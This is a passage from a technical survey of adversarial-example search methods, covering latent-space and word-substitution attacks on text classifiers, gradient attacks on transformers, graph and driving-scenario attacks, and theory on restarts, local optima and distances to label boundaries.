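Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder with two layers of codes, trained on short sentences from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs with entailment labels. The encoder compresses a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and the decoder turns this code back into a sentence. These codes follow no simple distribution, so a generator learns to produce them from 100 standard normal numbers, and an inverter learns to map them back to 100 numbers. To alter a sentence, the search passes it through the encoder and the inverter to get a 100-number code z′, samples new codes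 in shells around z′, and runs them through the generator and the decoder. The search needs only the classifier's label.

For entailment, Zhao and colleagues attacked three classifiers, and the search changed only the second sentence of each pair. The simplest classifier averages the word vectors, an LSTM reads the words in order, and a TreeLSTM follows the grammatical structure. In one pair, the first sentence was "The man walks among the large trees" and the second was "The man is lost in the woods". The true label is neutral, since the second sentence may or may not be true given the first. When the search replaced "lost" with "crying", the LSTM switched from neutral to contradiction, which is clearly wrong because a man can cry while walking among trees.

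In the other two results for this pair, the classifier's new label is correct. The TreeLSTM switched to contradiction at "The man is lost in a bed", which does contradict the first sentence. The simplest classifier had wrongly labelled the original pair a contradiction, and it switched to the correct label when "in the woods" became "at the woods". The search counts all three results as successes because it counts any change of label.

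Over 1,260 test sentences, the distance that a code had to move rose with the classifier's accuracy:

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average distance | Sentences on which it needed the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

These distances are between 1% and 3% of a typical code's length, whereas the same kind of search on digits had to move codes by 15% to 20%. This difference doesn't show that entailment classifiers are much more fragile, because the decoder can't change a sentence by less than a word, and a neighbouring code may produce a quite different word. When Zhao and colleagues perturbed the code of a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar, the results included a man playing an accordion and a man "playing with an elephant".

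In a small survey on 20 sentence pairs, people judged 86% of the sentences that fooled the LSTM to be grammatical and 81% to be similar to the original. For the TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%. The search has to go further to fool a better classifier, so the new sentence is less likely to keep the original meaning. Respondents were not asked which label the new pair should have, so we can't tell how many of these sentences are real errors.

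### Turning a translation into a label

A translation system returns a sentence rather than a class, so it's less obvious what should count as fooling it. Zhao and colleagues defined a probing function that returns yes or no for a given translation. The label-only search works unchanged with this function, and they ran it against Google Translate's English-to-German translation in October 2017.

One probe looked for dropped verbs by checking whether the English sentence contained two verbs and the German translation only one of them. Starting from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", the search reached "People sitting in a living room eating". Google Translate combined the German words for "living room" and "eating" into one noun, "Wohnzimmeressen", so the translation lost the verb "eating". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system often dropped English verbs ending in "-ing",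 but they give only a handful of examples and no failure rate.

Another probe checked only whether the translation contained "stehen", the German for "to stand". The search changed a sentence about a couple sitting on a sidewalk into one about a couple who "stand on the bench", and the translation was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a probe might help a German speaker learn English. It is worthless for testing the translator, because a correct translation can satisfy it, so the search's value as a test depends heavily on the choice of probe.

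### Searching over the words

Nesmachnow and Toutouh cite two text papers as trajectory-based in their review of latent-space searches. They also cite one of them, *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023), as an example of a heuristic algorithm in a passage on population-based methods. The other, *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), describes a search directly over the words of a text, with no latent space.

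Their method takes a list of acceptable substitutes for each word from an existing attack and decides which ones to use. For "I love this movie", with "like" and "favor" as substitutes for "love" and "film" and "picture" for "movie", there are nine versions including the original. A text of 20 words with four substitutes each has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. The search maximises a score f, either the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class or one minus its confidence in the correct class:

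1. Start from the original text.
2. List every version that differs from the current one by a single change. A change replaces a word, restores an original word, or swaps one replacement for another.
3. Query the classifier about each version. If the best one has a higher score than the current text, move to it and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the classifier makes a mistake or when no change raises the score.

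This search is trajectory-based and deterministic. It always starts from the same text and, if it fails, stops at a local optimum. The usual criticism of deterministic search implies that it should do badly against methods that keep a population of candidates. Liu and colleagues compared it with two such methods: particle swarm optimisation (PSO), in which candidates move towards the best ones found so far, and a genetic algorithm (GA), a type of evolutionary algorithm. Both kept 60 candidates and used the same substitutes as the local search. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

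| Task and classifier | Population method | Its result | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, BiLSTM | PSO | 72.8%, 2,931 | 74.7%, 246 |
| Entailment, BERT | PSO | 76.4%, 2,151 | 76.4%, 233 |
| Entailment, small network | GA | 33.8%, 2,989 | 42.8%, 128 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | GA | 94.6%, 2,257 | 99.3%, 665 |
| Film reviews, BERT | PSO | 94.8%, 5,375 | 94.2%, 4,332 |

The last row is the only one of 26 comparisons in which the local search had the lower success rate. Liu and colleagues say the local search reduced queries by an order of magnitude in six of the eight comparisons with population methods, but in their results the reduction in those six ranges from about 3-fold to 23-fold. In the other two it is less than twofold. The population methods stopped after 20 rounds, so a longer run might have found more adversarial examples, but it would have used even more queries.

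The remaining 18 comparisons were with simpler methods that change words one after another and never undo a change. The local search succeeded more often than these but used more queries. Against BERT on entailment, it succeeded 95.9% of the time with 279 queries, compared with 88.9% and 69 for the simpler method. On translation from English to French, an attack counted as successful if the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell to zero. Against a large transformer, the local search succeeded on 42.2% of sentences and the simpler method on 38.3%. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of their search that could only add replacements. Its success rate was consistently lower, evidently because it could not undo earlier choices.

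Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how bad a local optimum can be. Suppose that f is submodular, meaning that a replacement never adds more to the score when other replacements are already in place. If at least one word has three or more substitutes, every local optimum then scores at least half as much as the best possible version. But f was submodular for only one of the 300 texts they checked, and the theorem gives a weaker bound for the rest. Even half of the best score may not be enough to fool the classifier. If the best version of a review brings f to 0.9, a local optimum might reach only 0.45, and a classifier with two classes would still be right. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that local search works well. For one text, they tried every possible version and found that the local search had come close to the best one.

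Lists of substitutes don't guarantee that the original label still fits either. Three film fans labelled 100 altered reviews from the local search and 100 from PSO. They agreed with the original label on 78% of the first set and 79% of the second, compared with 87% for unaltered reviews. Some substitutions are very odd, such as one altered review's complaint about a "bookish snapshot with spongy plot". Liu and colleagues argue that attacks on whole sentences, which they say include the latent search of Zhao and colleagues, have more trouble keeping the label because they change the form of the text so much. The example of the man lost in a bed supports their argument, but nobody has compared word substitution and latent search on the same sentences with people judging the labels.

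### Blending words to recover a gradient

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) return to gradient descent in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, converts each word to a vector before processing it. It can therefore process a weighted average of word vectors, such as 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". This average doesn't correspond to a real word, but the classifier still returns scores for it, and the scores change smoothly with the weights.

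Their method, GBDA, keeps a table Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each word in the vocabulary. (The real units are tokens, which can be parts of words.) The weight of word j at position i is

π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T).

The noise g comes from a Gumbel distribution, so choosing the word with the largest Θ + g is the same as drawing a word at random with probabilities proportional to exp(Θ). The lower the temperature T, the closer the weights come to selecting a single word. If two words have values of 2 and 1 after the noise is added, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at T = 0.1. At a low temperature, the classifier's input is close to real text, but there is almost no slope to follow. Raising the temperature smooths the slope, but the input becomes a blend of words that never occurs in real text.

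The search starts with every entry in the table set to zero except those for the words of the original text, which are set to 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a value of 12 gives each original word an 84% chance of staying, so about three words in 20 would change at random before the first step. A value of 15 raises the chance to 99%. The search then takes 100 steps with Adam, averaging over ten draws of the noise at each step. The loss combines the classifier's margin with two penalties. One grows as the text becomes less probable under a language model, and the other grows as the text's meaning moves away from the original, as measured by an automatic score.

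Finally, the program draws up to 100 real sentences from Θ, stopping when one fools the classifier. This attack reduced a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. On MNLI, another collection of entailment pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from about 85% to between 7% and 10%. Each example took about 20 seconds to generate.

The table can also be used to attack a classifier that returns only labels. In their method, GBDA, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues optimised the table on GPT-2 and then tested up to 1,000 sentences drawn from it on BERT. On news, BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, which replaces words one at a time and needs the classifier's scores, reduced it to 10.6% with 213. On entailment, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy more than BERT-Attack on average but used more queries.

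Some of these successes have the same problem as the example of the man in the bed. In one entailment pair, the first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should stay below official limits where limits exist. The second says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration, so the correct label is contradiction. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the BERT-style classifier switched to entailment. But the edit roughly reverses the sentence's meaning, which makes entailment a defensible answer. The similarity penalty did not prevent this because sentences that differ by one small word get a high automatic similarity score.

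GBDA is a trajectory-based search because it changes one table step by step, with randomness at every step, but it does not search the codes of a generative model. For a 20-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000, the table has 600,000 numbers, compared with 100 in the codes of Zhao and colleagues. GBDA can replace words but can't insert or delete them, whereas a sentence decoder can rewrite the whole sentence. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the same blending to fragments of selected words and penalizes the result for its length and for how different it looks.

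An attacker could in principle combine the two approaches. A sentence decoder computes probabilities before it picks each word, so the attacker could use them to blend the word vectors, pass the blends to the classifier and follow the gradient back to the latent code. The search would adjust only 100 numbers and could change the length of the sentence, but the blends would still not match the vectors of real words.

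### Graph embeddings are not latent codes

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A link is either present or absent, so a gradient step can't change it slightly, just as it can't slightly change a word. Nesmachnow and Toutouh list the graph attack in *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) among trajectory-based searches.

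Unlike a generator, the embedding model starts from an existing graph and computes a vector for each node, which a classifier can then use to label the nodes. No network turns these vectors back into a graph, so an attacker can't search the embedding space and decode the result.

The method attacks the graph filter, a matrix that mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. A simple filter replaces each node's value with the average of its own value and those of the nodes linked to it. For example, if nodes A, B and C have values 1, 0 and 0, and only A and B are linked, the filter gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding a link between A and C changes the result to 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5, so one extra link changes two of the three values.

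An earlier version, *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (2019), explains that the filter can be computed from the adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes are linked, so damaging the filter this way means changing the graph itself. The attack measures the damage by how well a matrix of limited rank can approximate the filtered features. An embedding has only a few numbers per node, so it loses whatever such an approximation leaves out.

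This score needs no labels or predictions, so the attacker never queries the classifier and needs even less access than in the label-only attacks on images. Chang and colleagues report that the attack was effective on five kinds of embedding model. It provides no evidence for or against searching a generative model's latent space.

### Driving scenes: one code per vehicle

A latent search can work on a graph when the generator's output is continuous. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) uses one to test planners, the part of a self-driving car that decides where to drive. Its method, STRIVE, represents each vehicle as a node in a fully connected graph and gives each one a latent code. It then searches for codes that make the other vehicles drive in ways that cause the planner's car to crash.

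The generator is a traffic model trained on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. It predicts the next six seconds of motion from the past two seconds and a map. Its prior is a separate normal distribution of codes for each vehicle, computed from where that vehicle is and what the others around it are doing. The decoder turns the codes into accelerations and feeds these into a standard formula for how a steered vehicle moves, so even an implausible code can't make a car slide sideways.

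The planner is the obstacle to a gradient. Many planners are hand-written programs that choose among possible routes, and STRIVE assumes no access to their internals. It gets around this by giving the planner's own car a latent code too. At each step the search does the following:

1. Decode all the codes and show the other vehicles' paths to the real planner, which returns the path it would drive.
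2. Adjust the code of the planner's car so that the traffic model predicts this same path.
3. Use the predicted path as a differentiable stand-in for the planner, and take a gradient step on the other vehicles' codes to bring one of them closer to it.

The loss in step 3 adds up the squared distances between the planner's car and every other vehicle at every moment, each with a weight δ proportional to exp(−distance). It doesn't specify in advance which vehicle should collide, or when. If, at one moment, three vehicles are 2, 5 and 10 metres away, their weights are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0003, so lowering the loss mostly means bringing the nearest one closer.

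The same weights loosen the prior. Each vehicle is penalized for an unlikely code, and the penalty is multiplied by one minus the vehicle's total weight. In the example, the nearest vehicle receives only 5% of the penalty and the others nearly all of it. Rempe and colleagues introduced this because the recorded drives contain no collisions, so the search had difficulty producing any when every vehicle was strongly penalized. A penalty on implausible codes always carries this risk, because the search is meant to find rare events, which the prior penalizes.

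The researchers started from 1,200 recorded scenes and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to produce a useful collision. Their own rule-based planner collided in 27.4% of the altered versions of these scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. A second planner, which replays the recorded path without reacting, collided in 43.7%.

Some collisions may be unavoidable because other cars have boxed the planner in. STRIVE therefore runs a second latent search, which keeps the other vehicles on their paths and adjusts only the latent code of the planner's car to try to avoid the collision. This succeeded for 86.8% of the collisions with the rule-based planner, so about 24% of all attempts to cause a collision produced an avoidable one. However, the second search uses the other vehicles' future paths, which a real planner wouldn't have, so a real planner could perhaps have avoided fewer collisions.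 Rear-end collisions were the hardest to avoid, and the driver behind is often to blame for those.

Rempe and colleagues tested whether the traffic model was worth using by comparing it with a search that directly adjusts one vehicle's accelerations. They used only scenes in which both methods caused a collision with the replaying planner.

| | Direct search | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of the colliding vehicle (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
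| Colliding vehicle leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Collision avoidable | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE's advantage in time was larger. It needed six or seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles. The direct search took about 40 times as long, several hours per scene, because without the traffic model it has no stand-in for a planner that reacts and has to estimate the gradient by finite differences.

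The most common collisions that STRIVE found were head-on, where the rule-based planner is obviously weak because it can't leave its lane. Retuning the planner on the generated scenes reduced its collision rate on new generated scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a second group of settings, for use only in dangerous situations, kept the rate on ordinary scenes at 4.6% and reduced the rate on generated scenes to 54.3%. The researchers had built the planner and already knew that it couldn't change lanes, so the head-on collisions confirm that the search can expose a flaw, but don't yet show that it can find unknown ones.

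*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) targets a different component, the network that predicts where nearby road users will go next. Earlier attacks on such networks altered a vehicle's observed path directly, while EL-Attack combines changes to the path with optimisation in a latent space. A wrong prediction is also harder to identify than a collision. Once an attacker alters a car's past path, the recording no longer shows what the car would have done next, so the correct answer is an estimate.

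### What carries over between data types

| Method | What the search moves | Codes of a generative model? | What guides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Sentence code | Yes | Labels of random samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Words | No | Scores of all single changes |
| GBDA | Weights of words | No | Gradient |
| Chang and colleagues | Graph filter | No | Quality of the embedding |
| STRIVE | One code per vehicle | Yes | Gradient through a stand-in |

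STRIVE uses much the same gradient step as the searches on images, because a vehicle's position, like a pixel, can change by any amount. Its stand-in for the planner resembles the substitute classifiers in transfer attacks, but STRIVE corrects the stand-in at every step, whereas a transfer attack never checks its substitute against the target during the search. At the end, the predicted path of the rule-based planner's car was off by an average of 1.23 metres, less than a third of the car's length. The same correction should be possible for an image or text classifier that accepts queries.

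In driving scenes, the formula for vehicle motion rules out impossible movements for any latent code, but sentences and photographs have no equivalent guarantee of plausibility. Staying close to the original example also preserves the label less reliably in text than in images, since replacing "no" with "varying" can reverse what a sentence claims.

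## Why does the outcome depend on the starting point, and when does the search get stuck?

Two descents can share a generator, a classifier and a step size and still end differently, because each follows only the slope at its current code. An invented example with a code of a single number shows the effect. Suppose the margin is

m(z) = z⁴ − 8z² + 3z + 14.

This curve has two valleys, with a ridge between them at z ≈ 0.19. The left valley is lowest at z ≈ −2.09, where the margin is −8.1. The right valley is lowest at z ≈ 1.90, where the margin is still +3.9. The classifier is wrong only for codes between −2.68 and −1.26, where the margin is negative.

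Gradient descent with small steps always goes downhill, so it never crosses the ridge. Starting at 0.1, it reaches the left valley and finds an error. Starting at 0.3, it reaches 1.90, where the slope is zero, and stops without finding one. A single run succeeds 57.5% of the time, because that is how often a code drawn from a standard normal prior falls to the left of the ridge. Descent is still well worthwhile, since only 10% of random codes are errors without it.

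A random search that accepts only improvements also settles at 1.90. To escape, it has to cross the ridge in a single step, and the nearest better code on the other side is at −1.01, a distance of 2.9. About one proposal in 550 makes that jump if the steps have a standard deviation of 1, and about one in 330 million if the standard deviation is 0.5.

A deterministic search can also cross the ridge if its steps are long enough. At z = 3 the slope is 63, so a step size of 0.05 moves the code by 3.15, to −0.15, and three more steps bring it to an error at −1.61. With a step size of 0.01, the search from the same start ends at 1.90. Whether a start succeeds therefore depends on the step size as well as the margin.

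### How many restarts does it take?

If each start succeeds with probability p, k independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In the example, five starts all fail 0.425⁵ ≈ 1.4% of the time. The table applies this formula to some success rates from earlier sections and to two hypothetical ones.

| Search | Success per start | Starts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Logos against two traffic-sign detectors (Kotuliak and colleagues) | 67% and 76% | 3 |
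| The two-valley example | 57.5% | 4 |
| Codes of BigGAN (Lin and colleagues) | 14% | 20 |
| Logos against a third detector (Kotuliak and colleagues) | 5% | 59 |
| Hypothetical | 1% | 299 |
| Hypothetical | 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the first two rows, restarts guard against a bad starting point and take few steps. But against the third detector, each run took up to 2,000 steps, so 59 starts could take 118,000 steps for one logo.

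Having more numbers in the code can make good starts rarer or more common, depending on how many of them must reach a particular valley to produce an error. Suppose a code has ten numbers, each with its own pair of valleys like those above. If all ten must reach their left valleys, a random start succeeds 0.575¹⁰ ≈ 0.4% of the time, and it takes 757 starts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If only one must, a random start fails about once in 5,200 times.

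The formula also assumes that the search has the same chance of success on every image, but an average success rate can hide differences between images. Suppose the first start succeeds on half of the images. If every image has a 50% chance of success on each start, five starts leave about 3% of images without an adversarial example. If the search always succeeds on half of the images and never on the rest, five starts still leave 50% without one.

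A search that has to alter a particular photograph has less freedom. If the photograph's code in the example is 1.5 and the search may move it by at most 1, it can only reach codes between 0.5 and 2.5. That range contains no errors, so no algorithm could find one. If the search may move the code by up to 3, it can reach some errors, but descent from 1.5 still goes in the wrong direction. Random starts within this wider range would succeed 28% of the time.

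### Recovering a known image's code

More is known in theory about the related problem of finding the code z that produces a given image x by minimising ½‖G(z) − x‖². An attacker without an encoder has to solve this problem before altering a photograph, and Defense-GAN solves it for every input. Ongie, Jalal and colleagues note in *Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2020) that the problem is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every generator.

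Some generators are nevertheless easy. Hand and Voroninski (2018), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, studied networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. They assumed that the weights are independent normal numbers, that the layers add no constants, and that each layer is larger than the one before by at least a logarithmic factor. Then, with high probability, the loss has a downhill direction at every code outside two small regions. One region surrounds the true code z₀. The other surrounds −ρz₀, where ρ is a positive number that approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. (The all-zero code is a local maximum, so a search leaves it easily.)

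Random weights average out in a wide layer, so about half of the layer's units are active for any code. The slope of the loss then depends almost entirely on the lengths of the current code and the true code z₀, and the angle between them. The loss surface is therefore simple, with no scattered valleys to trap a search. If a search stalls near −ρz₀, reversing the sign of every number in the code brings it close to the true code.

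The loss loses this simplicity as the generator is trained. In *Surfing*, Song, Fan and Lafferty (2019) plotted the loss at different stages of training and found that it changed from a smooth surface to a wavy one. Using generators that produced small pictures of clothing, they then tested how often descent with Adam recovered the code of an image the generator itself had made. Each entry is based on 300 trials with random targets and starts, and a trial succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of the true code.

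| Generator | Method | 5 numbers in the code | 10 numbers | 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Direct descent | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DCGAN | Direct descent | 50.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| DCGAN | Surfing | 91.3% | 96.7% | 99.3% |
| WGAN | Direct descent | 48.3% | 75.0% | 91.0% |
| WGAN | Surfing | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| WGAN-GP | Direct descent | 46.7% | 63.7% | 69.7% |
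| WGAN-GP | Surfing | 92.0% | 97.7% | 99.0% |

Direct descent failed in 9% to 53% of trials on the three GANs but almost never on the autoencoder, so how a generator is trained strongly affects whether the search succeeds. The search mostly worked better in latent spaces with more dimensions, which suggests that high dimensionality alone does not make it get stuck.

Surfing uses copies of the generator saved every 40 training steps. It runs gradient descent first on the untrained network, whose loss is easy to descend, then uses each result as the starting point for the next copy, up to the finished generator. Each copy differs only slightly from the last, so the best code usually moves only a little. The method fails if the best code jumps far between copies. It also requires many descents, and direct descent did not get an equal number of restarts in the comparison. If all targets were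 equally hard, at least one of five starts with a 46.7% success rate would succeed about 96% of the time.

Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020), in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, found similar failures on a small GAN for handwritten digits. Gradient descent from a random code often failed to reproduce even an image that the generator had made. A method that works backwards through the generator one layer at a time did almost as well as one that was given the active units in advance. The image therefore contained the information needed to find the code, even though descent often failed to find it.

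According to Ongie and colleagues, gradient descent recovers latent codes well for medium-sized generators such as DCGAN but poorly for larger ones such as BigGAN. Lin and colleagues' latent attack also usually failed on BigGAN, although it used a short search and a different loss.

None of these results applies directly to an attack. Hand and Voroninski's proof requires untrained weights and a squared-error loss, whereas an attack passes the image through a trained classifier, which can add local minima. The failures on trained generators don't carry over either, because those searches had to find one particular code. An attack can stop at any code with a negative margin, and there may be many. Even a poor local optimum is enough if the classifier is wrong there.

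The remedies are just as hard to apply to an attack. Working backwards through the generator's layers requires a target image, which an attack doesn't have. Surfing would start with images from a barely trained generator, for which the classifier's margin means little.

### How far is the nearest change of label?

A bad start would matter less if errors were never far away. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a limit on the distance from a code to the nearest code with a different label. It applies to any classifier and any generator with a standard normal prior. If the classifier assigns half of all codes to each of two classes, the share of codes within a distance η of a change of label is at least

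2Φ(η) − 1,

where Φ(η) is the probability that a standard normal number is below η. For η = 2 this is 95.4%, so at most 4.6% of codes are further than 2 from a boundary. The limit stays the same however many numbers the code has, while a typical code's length grows with that number and is about 10 for 100 numbers.

The extreme case is a flat boundary through the all-zero code. A code's distance from that boundary is the absolute value of a standard normal number, which gives the formula. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that no other division into equal halves keeps the codes further from the boundary. If the boundary curves or forms isolated islands, more codes lie close to the boundary.

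With more classes, the distances shrink. These limits follow from the general form of the theorem when all classes are equally common:

| Number of classes | Half of all codes are within | 95% of codes are within |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The latent distances need no assumption that the generator is smooth. Fawzi and colleagues use smoothness only to convert them into distances between images.

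They also measured distances for a GAN that generates images of house numbers from codes of 100 numbers. The theorem implies that at least a quarter of the codes lie within 0.16 of a change of label. Their search, run on three classifiers, found a label change within about 0.06 for a quarter of the codes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the corresponding distances were between 0.025 and 0.036, and adversarial training barely increased them.

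Using random sampling, Zhao and colleagues reported average distances of 1.24 and 1.61 for two digit classifiers. By the theorem, the average can't exceed 0.47 for ten equally common classes when codes come from the prior. Their codes came from an inverter and may not follow the prior exactly, but the gap is consistent with the earlier calculation that sampling in shells greatly overestimates the distance.

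However, a change of label is not necessarily an error. The theorem applies to every way of labelling the images, including the correct one, so the nearest boundary may be where a 3 really turns into an 8.

Generators that take a class label avoid much of this ambiguity, but they also weaken the guarantee. When every image is supposed to show a 3, a good classifier gives nearly all codes the same label, so the two labels are far from equally common. If a share q of the codes produces errors, the same inequality puts at least

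Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η)

of all codes within η of an error. With q = 1%, half of the codes are within 2.3 and 95% are within 4.0. With q = 0.01%, the distances are 3.7 and 5.4, still only about half the length of a typical code of 100 numbers.

An attack may not be allowed to move that far. For digits, Song and colleagues set a soft limit of 0.1 on the change to each number in the code. For a code of 100 numbers, that is a distance of at most 1, and with q = 1% the inequality guarantees an error within that distance for only 9% of starts. The true share may be much higher, but the theorem allows the outcome to depend heavily on the starting point when the search must stay near it.

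Gradient descent can start near an error and still move away from it. In the two-valley example, 77% of random starts are within a distance of 2 from an error. A quarter of those, or 19% of all starts, are to the right of the ridge, so descent takes them away from the error.

Fawzi and colleagues' result suggests that if a search can move far from its starting point and accepts any wrong label, the starting point affects which change of label it finds more than whether it finds one. Some of that influence is useful for collecting varied errors, and Song and colleagues added a penalty partly to preserve it.

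### What restarts add in practice

The largest experiments on starting points come from pixel attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images of digits and everyday objects. (These attacks maximize the loss instead of minimizing the margin, so their local optima are peaks.) The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the permitted distance. But for each image, the final losses were nearly all alike, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues note that isolated higher peaks could still exist, though their runs found none.

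This pattern differs greatly from the two valleys, where one start ends at a margin of 3.9 and another at −8.1. If all of an image's peaks are about equally high, either nearly every start fools the classifier or nearly none does, so restarts matter only for images close to the threshold.

Recent results are consistent with this. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked seven classifiers trained to resist attacks, using up to 500 steps per image. They compared a single run with a version that jumped to a new random start whenever a run got stuck. Jumping lowered a classifier's accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points, from 48.19% to 47.85%. On that classifier, a failed run typically got stuck after fewer than 40 steps, so 500 steps were enough for about a dozen starts. The additional starts fooled the classifier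 on fewer than 1 in 100 of the images on which the first run had failed.

One reason for the small gain is that the starts were hardly different. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured how far apart the classifier's scores were for different starts around the same image. With ordinary random noise, the average distance between two starts was 0.38. Their own method, which uses the classifier's gradient to choose the starts, increased it to 6.41. It works as follows:

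1. Draw a random number between −1 and 1 for each class. Together these numbers form a direction w in the space of scores.
2. Take two gradient steps that change the image so that its scores move as far as possible along w.
3. Start the ordinary attack from the resulting image, and draw a new w for each restart.

With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, this lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack from 46.06% to 44.45%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.3%, and on digits the difference was only 0.1 points. A tuned version reached 44.00% on CIFAR-10 with 3,000 steps per image, while the best earlier attack needed 180,000 to reach 44.03%.

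In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) vary the target class instead of the starting point. Their test suite, AutoAttack, includes runs that target nine wrong classes in turn. Each target changes the loss, so a search that gets stuck aiming for one class may still make progress towards another from the same point. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers and nearly always measured lower accuracy than the designers had reported. But AutoAttack combines several kinds of attack, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of changing targets.

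Later papers treat restarts as a routine check. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) runs each attack from three starts and keeps the worst result for every image. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised the success rate on all four image collections, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Attackers who want the strongest possible result run many more descents. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) used 150 rounds of 20 parallel descents with random step sizes. In each round, eight of the 20 started from mixtures of the original data and the best solution so far, so those eight were not independent restarts.

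An attack that looks for the smallest possible change can also use its previous result when it restarts. The otherwise deterministic attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) restarts from random points half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example so far. More varied starting directions can also help attackers who see only labels. In *GuidedRay* (2026), they led to a first adversarial image more often and with fewer queries.

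How much of this applies to latent codes depends on the task. Two codes drawn from the prior usually decode to clearly different images, so restarts from random codes should already be more varied than restarts from noise around one photograph. Searching around the code of a real image is much closer to the pixel case. Adding a little noise to that code may produce nearly identical scores, and Tashiro and colleagues' two steps would be easy to apply to the code by passing the gradient through the generator.

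### Flat losses

A search can also stall far from any local optimum because the loss hardly changes around it. This happens readily with the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the classifier's confidence in the correct class. If s_i is the raw score of class i, before the classifier converts scores into confidences, the gradient of this loss is

(p_y − 1)·∇s_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i·∇s_i.

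When p_y is almost 1, every coefficient is almost 0. For example, if there are two classes and their scores differ by 20, the coefficients are about 2 in a billion. Dividing both scores by 10 raises the coefficients to 0.12 without changing which class scores higher.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Nearly all entries of the gradient were exactly zero after rounding, so a standard attack had almost no effect and the classifier looked robust. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the attack much more effective. They also proposed a loss that avoids the problem by dividing the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio.

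Some of the latent attacks in earlier sections are more likely than others to start where the loss is flat. Shaar and colleagues raise −log p_y, which can be flat at the start if the classifier is very confident. Song and colleagues lower −log p_t, where t is the wrong class they want. When p_t is close to 0, the gradient of that loss is about ∇s_y − ∇s_t, which doesn't shrink as the classifier grows more confident. The gradient of the margin doesn't shrink either. Adam and methods that use only the sign of the gradient largely ignore its size, so they can cope with very small gradients but not with exact zeros.

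The generator can stop a search even when the classifier's gradient is large. In the earlier example with three pixels, a classifier gradient of g = (3, −3, 0) gives Jᵀg = (0, 0), so the latent search doesn't move. A different loss won't help if it depends on the same two pixels in the same way. A new starting code might help, because J changes with the code. The small trainable pixel noise that Song and colleagues added in one version of their attack would also help.

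### Recognising a failed run

The simplest mistake is to overlook a point that has already fooled the classifier. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the standard attack in four widely used software libraries returned the last point of a run even if only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Checking every step adds little computation, since the search already runs the classifier each time. Song and colleagues' latent attack checks only the final image of each run, so it may miss images that fooled the classifier earlier and restart unnecessarily.

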